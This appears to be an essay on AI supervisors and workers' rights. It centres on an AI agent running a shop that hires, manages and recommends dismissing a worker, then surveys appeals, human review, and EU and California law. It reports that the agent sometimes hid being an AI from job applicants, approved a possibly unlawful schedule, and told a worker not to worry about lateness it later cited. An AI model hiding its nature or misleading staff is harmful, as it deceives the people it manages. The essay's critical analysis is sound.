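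That would be a very high error rate for any dismissal procedure. But workers with a grievance may be more willing to talk to a human rights organization, which would inflate the figure. With only 40 people, chance alone could also shift it by about 15 percentage points either way. On the other hand, the figure is biased downward because it includes only mistakes that a company acknowledged, so a driver who gave up and switched to another app counts as rightly removed. Platforms could settle the question by publishing how many accounts they close and how many they reopen, with reasons.

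Years of good work don't necessarily protect a worker from dismissal. *From Hire to Fire*, an article in the University of Miami's business law review, describes an Amazon Flex delivery driver whom an automated system cut off in 2021 after years of high performance. When he complained, he received generic, automated replies.

Something similar can happen in conventional jobs. The Conversation's *This man was fired by a computer* describes a worker named Diallo, whose former manager had failed to renew his contract on a new computer system. Other automated systems then carried out the steps of his dismissal, and his managers couldn't explain the process or overrule it. The article attributes this to the absence of AI, since none of these systems had any knowledge of human resources or could recognize the usual reasons for a dismissal. A language model does have such knowledge, so it might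 have detected that nobody had any reason to dismiss Diallo.

### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, an AI research startup, opened Andon Market in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company signed a three-year lease and put an AI agent called Luna in charge of opening a profitable shop there, with a budget of $100,000, a company credit card and internet access. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired people for the physical work. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. It says nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

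Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. It sometimes didn't disclose that it was an AI unless they asked. Luna explained that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse people and probably deter good applicants. But anyone who would turn down an AI boss needs to know before giving up another job.

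About two weeks after the opening, Luna answered questions from the public in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*. When asked whether it could fire employees, Luna replied "technically yes, but I wouldn't do it lightly", and said it would first work with anyone whose performance became a problem.

At first Luna was a lenient manager, although it tightened its phone rule after seeing a worker on camera. Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona. When the café needed a barista, its lead agent advertised the job, screened résumés, held phone interviews and made offers by itself (Fortune, 2026). Together, Luna and Mona approved all 26 leave requests they received and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, which summarizes Andon Labs' findings.

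Staff presumably liked getting the time off. But an agent that approves every request shows little sign of weighing anyone's circumstances, and the colleague who covers the shift may need the day off more. Agreeing to everything can even hurt the person who asked. Luna also approved a schedule of seven working days in a row, which TechFeed notes may have broken California labour law. Andon Labs, as the employer, would have been liable.

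Luna was also unreliable. It lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in. The Next Web reports that when two visitors tried to buy something in June, Luna was offline and the employee on duty couldn't accept any form of payment because nobody had authorized it.

### Late for 17 shifts out of 23

Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before it hired anyone. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) describes its attendance policy, under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One worker then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and on one of those days opened the shop 68 minutes late while working alone.

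Luna should have warned the worker early. The worker was on time for only six shifts, so the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift, which at three shifts a week was within the first three weeks. A warning then would have left the worker at least 14 shifts in which to improve. According to TechFeed, Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals and let the rest pass. The Chinese report *全球首例AI老板炒员工真相* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that Luna told the worker not to worry too much about being late.

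Andon Labs said the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026) lists limited working memory among several weaknesses the company noted. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works for months has to save notes and look them up again. The handbook evidently still existed, since Luna found it when told to search. The daily messages about stock and opening hours had probably not prompted a search for the lateness rule.

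A simple system like Rosa's handset wouldn't have this problem, because it would count the late arrivals in the past 30 days and flag the worker when the count reached three. A language model would be much better at finding out why the worker was late, because it could ask. An employer could use ordinary software for the counting and leave only the conversation to the agent.

*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee* (Barmann, 2026) describes other complaints besides lateness. Luna approved a request to buy snacks with the company card and then changed its mind, but the worker bought them anyway. Another time, the worker said they were going to the store, and Luna replied "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop.

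Andon Labs eventually told Luna to make "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna found the policy but at first recommended only a verbal caution, according to TechFeed, or a written warning, according to 凤凰网. In TechFeed's account, the researchers then pointed out that the employee had already had several formal conversations, including written warnings. Luna reviewed the whole history and recommended dismissal because of the lateness, the spending, the ignored instructions and general unreliability. It also offered the alternative of a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.

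People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal. Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026) reports that Luna had advised doing this in a conversation, so a human had to deliver the news. Barmann writes that Luna went through the process of informing the worker and the other staff, so it may have planned these steps and left the conversation to a person.

### Who decided

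Humans chose which worker to review and when, asked whether the worker was a good fit, and corrected Luna's first answer before approving its second. Andon Labs therefore overstated Luna's part when it called this the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that company policy is for human managers to intervene only if the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision. Tolerating lateness, as Luna's first answer did, is neither illegal nor unethical, but the humans still intervened.

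The case therefore resembles a manager asking a chatbot for advice. Bosses were already doing this, according to *Your manager might be asking AI whether or not they should fire you* (Gilman, 2025). The main difference is that Luna had also supervised the worker, so it based its advice on a record it had kept badly.

This way of starting a review would be dangerous in a larger workplace. Suppose 100 of the 400 pickers in Rosa's warehouse have broken the lateness rule and the agent has overlooked all of them. A manager who dislikes Rosa asks the agent to check her record. The agent correctly finds that she broke the rule and recommends a warning. Rosa can't dispute the finding, but she is the only picker facing a warning because the manager asked only about her. To treat the pickers fairly, the manager would have to ask the agent for everyone with three late arrivals in the past 30 days.

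### Was the dismissal fair?

Distributive justice concerns the outcome, and the dismissal is fairly easy to defend on that ground. The worker was late for about three shifts in four, and Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human boss would probably have fired them much sooner. Colleagues who came on time could reasonably have resented getting no credit for it. Still, Luna's alternative shows that dismissal wasn't the only reasonable penalty. Whether Luna pays workers fairly is a separate question of distributive justice. In April, SFist, which published Barmann's article, ran a headline that Luna was paying female employees less. Differences in jobs or experience could explain a pay gap in such a small group, but somebody should check whether they do.

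The procedure was much worse. Only about a third of the late arrivals were in the formal record. Since Luna had lost the rota at least once, a careful reviewer would also have checked each late arrival against the schedule the worker had received. The Next Web and TechFeed describe the decision in detail, but neither mentions anyone asking the worker for an explanation. Someone who is late so often may have a school run or a bus timetable that makes the start time impossible, and a later shift might have solved the problem.

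The biggest failure was inconsistency. A lateness rule can be fair whether it is strict or relaxed, but switching from relaxed to strict without telling anyone is unfair. Every late arrival that passed without comment suggested to the worker that the shop didn't really apply the rule, and being told not to worry would have confirmed it. People reasonably go by the rules their supervisor enforces, so a worker who could have caught an earlier bus had little reason to do so.

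Human resources advice usually takes consistency to mean treating different workers alike. Business Management Daily's *Fire an Employee Legally* tells employers who fire one worker for breaking a rule to fire others who break it, unless they can document a good reason not to. The same reasoning should apply to one worker at two different times. If Andon Market accepted the eleventh late arrival but dismissed the worker after the seventeenth, it should be able to explain what had changed, which was mainly that somebody had reminded Luna of the rule.

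Nobody needs a handbook to know that a shop shouldn't open 68 minutes late, and managers would have good reason to punish the first offence if leniency took away an employer's right to enforce a rule. But an employer that has tolerated lateness can stop doing so and still give workers notice. It can announce that the rule will apply from Monday and start counting from zero. Luna's alternative, a final warning and two weeks to improve, would have come close to this and cost the shop very little.

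Reports differ on what the worker had heard before the dismissal, which affects how unfair it was. The Next Web says that Luna issued escalating warnings and arranged extra training for months, without taking any contractual action. 凤凰网 also mentions repeated warnings and training. TechFeed refers to earlier written warnings, but it also reports that Luna and Mona never warned anyone over the 27 late arrivals in Andon Labs' first study. That study may have covered an earlier period or counted only formal warnings, not reminders sent by chat.

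The dismissal was slow but reasonably fair if the worker had been warned in writing that further lateness could end the job, but not if they got only friendly reminders and an assurance that lateness didn't matter much. Andon Labs could settle this by publishing the messages, if the worker agreed.

SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, advises employers to give new hires the handbook and get written acknowledgement that they have read it. An employer could use the signature to prove that the worker knew the policy from the first day, but the worker could still reasonably believe a manager who later said not to worry. The failure of informational justice would therefore remain.

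The shop did best on interpersonal justice. The advice that a person should break the news in conversation was right, and far more considerate than letting someone discover that their login no longer works. "STOP" in capitals resembles the messages on Rosa's old handset, although an unattended shop is a better reason for capitals than fourteen idle minutes. Telling the other staff was also necessary because they had shifts to cover, but they needed to know only that their colleague had left, not why.

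### What other models recommended

Andon Labs replayed the case with seven language models, three times each. TechFeed reports that four of them recommended dismissal every time and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. In general, the more capable models chose dismissal more consistently. Andon Labs also tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model with a reputation for flattery, after someone on social media predicted that it wouldn't fire the worker. GPT-4o recommended dismissal in 20% of runs.

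Three runs are too few to rank the models. If a model recommends dismissal with probability *p* each time, the chance that it does so in all three runs is

$$P(\text{3 out of 3}) = p^3$$

A model that would dismiss the worker 70% of the time has about a 34% chance of doing so in all three runs, so it could easily look completely consistent. A model that would dismiss the worker half the time has a one in eight chance of never doing so in three runs. The results still show that the choice of model can decide whether a worker keeps a job, since GPT-4o and the four strictest models differed widely on the same facts.

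The reruns don't show that the stricter models judged better. More capable models may have read the record more thoroughly, but they may also be better at guessing that an employer who asks whether somebody is "really the right fit" expects the answer no. Andon Labs could distinguish these explanations by asking whether the worker deserved another chance. A model that weighs the record should reach much the same judgment either way. Because people had already raised the lateness in the original case, the reruns are also little evidence of whether any of these models would have noticed it unprompted.

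Luna's search for a replacement casts further doubt on its judgement. It had just recommended dismissing a worker partly for unreliability, yet the candidate it recommended had, according to Barmann, missed the first scheduled interview and may have been underqualified. The models recommended hiring this person in all 21 reruns. When Andon Labs reminded them what the dismissed worker had done, they decided in 18 of the 21 to check references first. Luna couldn't reach any of the referees, but it gave the candidate a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring them, as the models did in 17 of 21 reruns. Andon Labs finally required at least one reference, and the candidate didn't get the job.

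It isn't clear which model was managing the shop. The Star and TechFeed name Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs may have upgraded Luna along the way, and evidently did so later, because a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, from December 2026, shows Luna running on Claude Fable 5.2. An upgrade matters to staff because the new model may be stricter than the one that hired them, even though the name and the handbook stay the same. If one model tells a worker not to worry about lateness, the company should make sure its successor has that message before it recommends anything.

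### How far one shop can be a guide

Accounts of how the staff felt differ sharply. Ynetnews reports that other workers described working under an AI manager as "nauseating and disgusting". A part-time employee who had been there from the start told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called the boss "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal hadn't unsettled him. He described his former colleague as unreliable and strange to work with, and he was more worried that Luna wasn't running the shop profitably.

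Both reports could be accurate, since different people may have been speaking at different times. According to Pirate Wires, Luna had hired only three people before the dismissal, so one person's opinion is a large share of the total. A worker can also find a job easy without feeling respected. An absent boss doesn't insult workers, but it leaves them with no one to listen to them. The worker who had to turn away customers while Luna was offline needed a manager then.

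The guaranteed pay makes it hard to apply this case to other workplaces. Staff at Andon Market also know that a human employer oversees Luna and will review a dismissal, and that journalists are watching. A temporary picker who depends on next week's shifts would probably be far more frightened by the same message from the same software. Andon Labs also has a reason to publicize the case, and Barmann suggests that the shop has no clear purpose except to market the company.

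Luna's leniency may not carry over to other businesses either. The shop hasn't made a profit, and Andon Labs says it never expected one, so overlooking a late opening lost it little money it was counting on. A retailer with thin margins would probably tell its agent to enforce attendance and would fix the memory problem within weeks. Petersson said the experiment didn't show that an AI boss is more ruthless than a human one, but he also warned that developers are increasingly training models to be ruthless and follow goals. If he is right, workers at such a retailer would be more likely to suffer from an agent that applies every rule at the first opportunity, much as the platforms already do, than from one that forgets rules.

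## Appeals, human review and the law

People at Andon Labs checked Luna's recommendation before they dismissed the shop worker, apparently without asking for the worker's side. A check like this can catch a software mistake, but it can't reveal what only the worker knows, such as why nobody scanned anything in aisle 9 for fourteen minutes.

Contestation is a worker's challenge to a decision, whether by appeal, complaint, collective action or court case. Most laws on AI supervisors rely on human review, in which a person re-examines an automated decision and has the information and authority to change it. Companies sometimes offer a review by someone who lacks the information, the authority or both.

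### Rosa appeals

Suppose Rosa appeals against the loss of her Saturday overtime. She needs notice of the decision, the reasons for it, access to the record, a reviewer with authority to change it, a deadline, protection from retaliation, and a remedy if she is right. A company can provide all of these on paper without giving her an effective appeal in practice.

Notice is useless if it comes too late for the worker to use. A company could give Rosa 48 hours to appeal but send the message at the start of her two days off, so the deadline could pass before she sees it. The 48 hours should start when she is next at work.

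A company may give clear reasons but keep changing them. For example, Rosa proves she was clearing the aisle, and the reviewer answers that her error rate was also rather high. If the company can produce a new reason whenever a worker disproves the old one, no appeal can succeed. It should defend the decision only on the reason it originally gave, or make a new decision that she can appeal separately.

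Rosa's access to the record has to include the part that could clear her. Her own log shows a gap from 10:12 to 10:26, but it would show the same gap if she had been on her phone. The useful evidence is in her colleagues' logs, where scans beyond the pallet stop and resume at the same times. Sending her three thousand coded rows about herself would not help her. The company could instead send the scan times for the whole aisle, with the names removed.

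The deadline for answering an appeal must come before the penalty harms the worker, and the company must face a consequence for missing it. A platform loses little by taking three weeks to answer a driver it has suspended. If the penalty lapsed when the deadline passed, the platform would have a reason to answer sooner.

Fear of reprisal can make even a strong appeal a bad bet. Say the shift is worth €100 and Rosa thinks she has a 40% chance of winning it back. She also thinks there is a one in ten chance that an annoyed manager will cut her hours over the next few months, which would cost her €500:

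$$0.4 \times 100 = 40 \qquad \text{but} \qquad 0.1 \times 500 = 50$$

A worker is better off not appealing if her manager might cut her hours in response. A policy against retaliation won't help much if she has to prove the manager's motive. It would help more if the company had to justify any cut in her hours during the months after an appeal.

Repair means restoring what the worker lost. If somebody else has already worked Rosa's shift, the company should pay her for it. It should also correct the fourteen minutes in every record and in any score that used them, and look for other pickers who lost shifts after clearing an aisle, so that each of them doesn't have to discover the same error and win the same appeal.

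### A reviewer who can disagree

Rosa's appeal goes to Helen Marsh, the shift manager. Helen can check whether Rosa was clearing a pallet, but she is responsible for the overtime rule, so somebody else should judge whether the rule is fair.

A reviewer's formal authority is also of little use without time to investigate. A reviewer who handles 120 appeals in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, and calling the colleague who saw the pallet might take ten. The reviewer will therefore read the same log that the software used and reach the same conclusion.

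If the review screen lets a reviewer uphold a warning with one click but requires a written justification and a director's approval to cancel it, most warnings will stand whatever the evidence. The company could require a written reason for either decision. It could also have reviewers read the worker's account before they see the software's recommendation.

*From Tool to Agent* describes people who deal with the public in a similar position. Its interviews with 16 workers in the United States included five bankers. Their software approved or refused loans, and they had to explain its refusals to customers. The researchers call this accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that workers remain answerable for outcomes after some or all of the authority has moved to an AI. Doctors in the same study also used AI but still made the final decision, so they needed explanations that helped them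 check the AI's suggestions.

A team leader who reads out a model's warnings can easily end up like the bankers. Rosa will bring her objection to him because he is the person in front of her. If he can't correct the log or suspend the penalty, he can only repeat the message, and after a few such conversations they will both know he can't do more. He needs the power to suspend a penalty, even if someone more senior makes the final decision.

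### How Wikipedia's editors changed a bot

In a January 2026 paper in *MIS Quarterly*, Nadine Ostern, Jason Thatcher and colleagues studied a case in which people managed to change the software that judged them. University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* summarizes the paper. In 2010 Wikipedia introduced ClueBot, a program that automatically removed spam, profanity and deliberate falsehoods. It caught about 70% of the edits that people had identified as vandalism, but it sometimes removed edits by contributors who had done nothing wrong.

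A Wikipedia committee decided what bots were allowed to do and held its discussions in public. Researchers analysed weeks of these debates among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders. Editors couldn't alter the bot ClueBot themselves, so they took their objections to the committee, which raised them with the developers. The developers refined ClueBot's rules and limited its authority, and contributors got formal ways to challenge its judgements. Error rates fell over time.

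According to the university's account, this process led to the improvement. That is plausible, but developers usually fix some errors in a new program anyway, and there was no committee-free version of Wikipedia for comparison.

Limiting such a bot means that vandalism takes longer to remove. Geiger and Halfaker studied four periods in the first half of 2011 when its successor, ClueBot NG, was down for days or weeks. Damaging edits then stayed up almost twice as long. People eventually removed most of what the bot would have caught, but readers saw more vandalism in the meantime and volunteers had more to clean up. An employer who switches off an AI supervisor during a dispute might similarly find that team leaders can do its work, but more slowly.

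Most of the differences between a warehouse and Wikipedia make automated decisions harder to contest in a warehouse. When a bot reverts a Wikipedia edit, anybody can restore it in seconds, and the editor can quit without losing income. Edits and objections are public, so other people can see when the bot gets something wrong. Rosa's log is private, and her employer chose the software without needing approval from a committee of her fellow pickers. Her employer could copy Wikipedia's use of an approval committee fairly cheaply.

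Even on Wikipedia, the people who argued before the committee weren't necessarily those the bot treated worst. Later research by Halfaker and others linked the loss of new editors partly to automated tools that rejected their contributions. A newcomer whose first edit disappears within seconds may never learn that the committee exists. An appeals process would just as easily miss new pickers, who make the most mistakes and know the fewest people.

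### What the GDPR gives European workers

Employers don't have to set up a committee like Wikipedia's whenever an editor or a picker wants one. The law determines what workers can insist on. In the EU, the broadest protection comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that has applied since 2018 and covers both employees like Rosa and gig workers.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An employer that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the worker obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A separate article entitles the worker to meaningful information about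 the logic involved.

Dismissal is clearly significant enough. One lost Saturday shift might not be, although losing every Saturday probably would be. The word "solely" is harder to apply, because an employer could try to escape the article by having somebody click "approve". European data protection authorities have rejected this in their guidance, which requires meaningful involvement by a person with the authority and competence to change the decision.

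The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test in April 2023. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers in the UK and Portugal after its software detected signs of fraud, and the drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European base. Uber argued that employees on a risk team in Kraków had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown that the review was much more than symbolic, and nobody had given the drivers a hearing.

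Two related judgments dealt with drivers' requests for information from Uber and from Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that also operated in the UK. The court treated several processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices and giving drivers a fraud probability score. The companies objected that explanations would reveal trade secrets. The court didn't think this justified refusing to explain decisions that affected drivers' income.

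The rulings give Rosa an argument, but using it could take years. The drivers had lost at first instance two years earlier, and they needed lawyers, money and a union's support to continue. A temporary picker who has lost a shift won't pursue a case like that on her own.

A December 2023 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, may extend the protection to scores that go to a human manager. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, a call centre's ranked list could count as the decision if the team leader always warns whoever is at the bottom, which would make it harder for a company to avoid the protection by involving a manager who never disagrees with the list.

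### The Platform Work Directive

Gig workers in the EU should now have much more detailed rights under the Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024. It covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* describes its main elements as a presumption that these workers are employees, which the platform can rebut, and the EU's first algorithmic transparency duties. The rules on data, explanation and review also protect people who are genuinely self-employed.

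Under Article 9, a platform must tell a courier in writing, by her first working day, which kinds of decisions its automated systems take or support, the main factors behind those decisions, and the grounds for closing an account. She should already have this information if the app later flags her for suspected fraud.

Under Article 10, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The people who oversee the system need the competence, training and authority to override its decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or punish them for doing so. This last protection is unusual, but sensible, because a reviewer who fears for her job won't overturn many decisions.

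The platform must give the courier written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. Under Article 11 she can discuss them with a contact person and ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it, or compensate her if correction is impossible. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions in future, which could mean changing the system or no longer using it.

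Article 7 bars a platform's automated systems from processing data about a worker's emotional or psychological state or her private conversations, and from collecting data while she isn't working or offering to work. They also may not use her data to predict whether she will join a union or to infer such things as her health, religion or migration status. Because these practices are banned outright, a worker doesn't have to appeal to prove, for example, that an app wrongly guessed she was pregnant.

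These provisions cover every element of Rosa's appeal, but some could still offer little protection in practice. Two weeks without earnings is a long time for a courier. The reviewer works for the platform, not for an independent body. A person can also make a decision in four seconds, so courts will probably have to decide how much thought the directive requires.

Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that on that day the Commission urged them to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively". Many were late. Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026) described progress across the EU as slow in August. The Czech Republic had a draft by then, but expected its main provisions to apply only from January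 2027. Germany was still drafting its law in May and didn't plan to extend it beyond platforms, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). The law firm CMS's guide *From gig to guarantee* records that Hungary hadn't begun.

The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and a courier generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. Where a country has passed no law to implement it, she still has to rely on the GDPR. The Commission can take late governments to court, but that does little for a courier whose account is closed in the meantime.

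The national laws may also differ a good deal. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an analysis of Germany's plans, notes that the directive sets minimum standards and leaves much of the detail to member states. It argues that the debate has increasingly narrowed to legal classification. If so, lawmakers may focus on whether a courier counts as an employee and give little attention to how she can challenge the app's decisions.

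### The AI Act and emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act covers ordinary workplaces such as Rosa's. Since February 2025, it has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban therefore covers software that detects anger in an employee's voice but not software that looks for angry words in her emails.

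A California case shows why workers might want both kinds banned. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for the health company Kaiser Permanente, has struggled with software that scores her empathy, because she has a hoarse voice. An appeal wouldn't help her much, since she could correct one score but would still be hoarse on the next call. In the EU, the employer might argue that the software rates how a worker sounds to patients and doesn't infer what she feels. A court might not accept that distinction, but workers shouldn't have to go to court over the way software scores a hoarse voice.

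The Act also classifies many AI systems that allocate work, evaluate workers or inform dismissals as high-risk. From 2 December 2027, employers who use these systems will have to have people with the necessary competence, training and authority oversee them, and tell workers about a system before it goes into use. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

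The Act's duties may never cover Rosa's old handset. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that some algorithmic management tools fall outside the Act's definition of AI. The handset, which compares idle minutes with a limit set by a manager, is probably one of them, because people wrote all its rules. The language-model agent that replaced it could be high-risk. A company might therefore face fewer duties with the cruder system, even though only the agent can ask Rosa what happened.

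### Whether the Quality Jobs Act will fill the gap

An employee in an ordinary warehouse therefore has weaker rights against an AI supervisor than a courier will have. The Commission plans to address this in a Quality Jobs Act. Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026), a Slovak news report of 7 December, states that the proposal was expected on 15 December and that unions were already asking the Commission to rework the text.

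On 17 December 2025 the European Parliament adopted *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a resolution with recommendations for legislation. Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* reports that the European Commission, in its reply, committed to a legislative act but left its content open until it had consulted employers and unions. The Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) describes the aims as making automated decisions "more transparent and human-centred" and protecting employees from excessive monitoring. The second round of consultation ended on 28 September.

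Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to guarantee independent human review, require employers to suspend harmful systems, and keep employers responsible for software they buy. Without that last rule, Rosa could face an argument she can't win, in which her employer blames the handset's maker and the maker blames the employer's settings.

Even if the Commission publishes a strong proposal this month, the Parliament and national governments still have to agree on it. If it is a directive, countries will then need time to pass their own laws. The Platform Work Directive took about three years from proposal to adoption, and countries got two more years to put it into national law. An employer choosing an AI supervisor today shouldn't wait for the act to decide what a fair appeal looks like.

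### California's "No Robo Bosses" laws

In the United States, an employer can usually dismiss someone without giving a reason, so a right to an explanation changes more there than in most of Europe. California's legislature passed its first No Robo Bosses Act, SB 7, in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. According to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025), the bill would have stopped businesses from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, and banned them from using such systems to punish workers for unionizing or to infer their religion.

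Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act that October. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*, he accepted that the tools carried risks but thought the bill was too broad, partly duplicated existing rules and could harm businesses. The bill would also have required employers to notify employees and job applicants in writing whenever AI was used for employment decisions. California had already finalized two sets of AI regulations that year, according to Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers to Provide Notice*.

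A year later, on 30 September 2026, Newsom signed a new version, SB 947. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* describes it as the first law of its kind in the country. It bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline anyone. According to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which draws on reporting by CNBC, employers that rely "primarily" on such a system must have a human reviewer corroborate the decision with other information, such as managers' evaluations, peer reviews or the personnel file. They must also give the worker written notice that they primarily used AI, a description of the data, and the name of a person who can explain further.

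The duty to corroborate is a good idea because it forces the reviewer to look at something other than the score. It works less well if the other information came from the same source as the score. Rosa's manager may describe her as slow in his evaluation because he has been reading her idle time every week. Real corroboration would come from somebody who had watched her work.

The word "primarily" is also open to interpretation. A manager who fires someone after seeing a low score can claim that the score was only one factor, and the worker, who never gets the notice, won't know there was anything to dispute. The published summaries also don't mention a right of appeal. The worker gets a person who can explain the decision but may be unable to change it.

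The differences between the three sets of rules are easiest to see side by side.

| | Courier, EU directive | Warehouse employee, GDPR | Employee, California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Significant ones that software takes or supports | Significant ones that software takes alone | Discipline and dismissal that rest mainly on software |
| What the worker learns | Written reasons by the day an account closes | The logic involved, in meaningful terms | That the employer used AI, and which data |
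| What a human does | Decides on closure, and reviews it on request | Intervenes on request and considers the worker's view | Corroborates the decision with other information |

SB 947 was part of a larger package. Johnson reports that unions campaigned for nine AI bills and got seven. According to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), a statement from the governor's office, employers must also disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff and may not put workplace surveillance tools in bathrooms. The package also bans using AI to predict employees' emotional states, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites the Guardian. California statutes usually take effect in the January after the governor signs them, so most workers will first see the results in 2027.

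An older, less well-known California law might help Rosa more. Since 2022, large warehouses there have had to give workers a written description of any quota, and may not set one that prevents them from taking breaks or using the bathroom. A worker who thinks a quota has done this can ask for the last 90 days of her own speed data. If the employer punishes her within 90 days of her first request that year, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. That makes it much easier to prove a manager's motive. New York, Washington and Minnesota have since passed similar laws.

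Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as discipline and discharge, and has banned uses that discriminate. Seattle requires apps to give many gig workers 14 days' notice before deactivating them, except for serious misconduct. These workers must also receive the records behind the decision and a way to challenge it. A driver using the same app can therefore have different rights outside the city.

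### A treaty for platform workers

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted Convention No. 193 at its annual conference on 12 June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty with binding labour standards for gig work. It covers algorithmic management as well as pay, safety and social security. According to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026), it applies to all digital labour platforms and to their workers whatever their employment status, which matters because platforms often argue that their workers aren't employees.

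Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work* reports that the vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. Governments, unions and employers all have delegates who vote at the conference, so the margin suggests that many employers' delegates found the text acceptable. But voting for a convention doesn't oblige a country to adopt it. Garcia (2026), in *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy*, notes that member states must ratify it and put it into their own law. A courier can't sue her platform under the convention until her country has done both.

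### What employers object to

Employers' most obvious objection is cost. Suppose the 400 pickers in Rosa's warehouse receive 60 warnings a month, and a proper check of each takes 25 minutes of a manager's time at €30 an hour:

$$60 \times \tfrac{25}{60} \times 30 = 750$$

That comes to €750 a month, or less than €2 per picker. A company that issues 6,000 warnings a month, or fifteen per picker, would pay a hundred times as much and might reconsider whether it needs so many. The cost of review depends mainly on how many penalties a company issues, so it discourages trivial ones. The estimate leaves out legal advice, record-keeping and software changes, which are a greater burden for a small firm than for Amazon.

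A better objection is that human review can be too slow. If a passenger reports a drunk driver at two in the morning, the platform wants to suspend the driver's account immediately, but the EU directive requires a person to decide. A large platform can afford to have someone on the night shift, but a small delivery firm may struggle to. The law could reasonably let software suspend an account for a few hours in an emergency, as long as the company compensates drivers it later clears.

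Companies also worry that workers who know the rules will game them. This worry is most justified for fraud detection, since a full account of how it works would help people commit fraud. Yet Uber could have told each driver which trips looked suspicious without publishing its method. If an explanation would let workers meet a target without doing the work, the company has probably chosen the wrong target.

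The complaint about breadth is also partly valid. A law that required notice for every spreadsheet used to assign shifts would produce so many notices that nobody would read them. SB 947 avoids much of this problem by concentrating on discipline and dismissal. But it leaves out ordinary scheduling, so it wouldn't cover an employer who cut Rosa's hours to almost nothing without disciplining her.

Finally, an employer might ask why the law should be stricter with software than with people. In California a manager can usually dismiss someone on a whim without explanation, but a manager who relies on a careful model has to corroborate the result and send a notice. This could push firms back towards arbitrary dismissals. The criticism is fair, but it supports giving reasons to everyone who loses a job at least as well as giving them to no one. The difference also has a practical justification,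 because one faulty setting can affect four hundred pickers in a morning, and a manager acting on a whim usually can't affect that many.

### One worker's rights and a union's

Suppose Rosa wins her appeal. Helen checks the aisle's scans, deletes the fourteen minutes and pays Rosa for the shift. The next picker who clears a pallet still loses a shift, because the appeal corrected Rosa's record but didn't change the idle-time rule. Most individual rights have this limit, since a reviewer asks whether the company applied its rule correctly and seldom whether it should have the rule. Aloisi and De Stefano similarly argue that a system can comply with the GDPR and still impose unreasonable targets.

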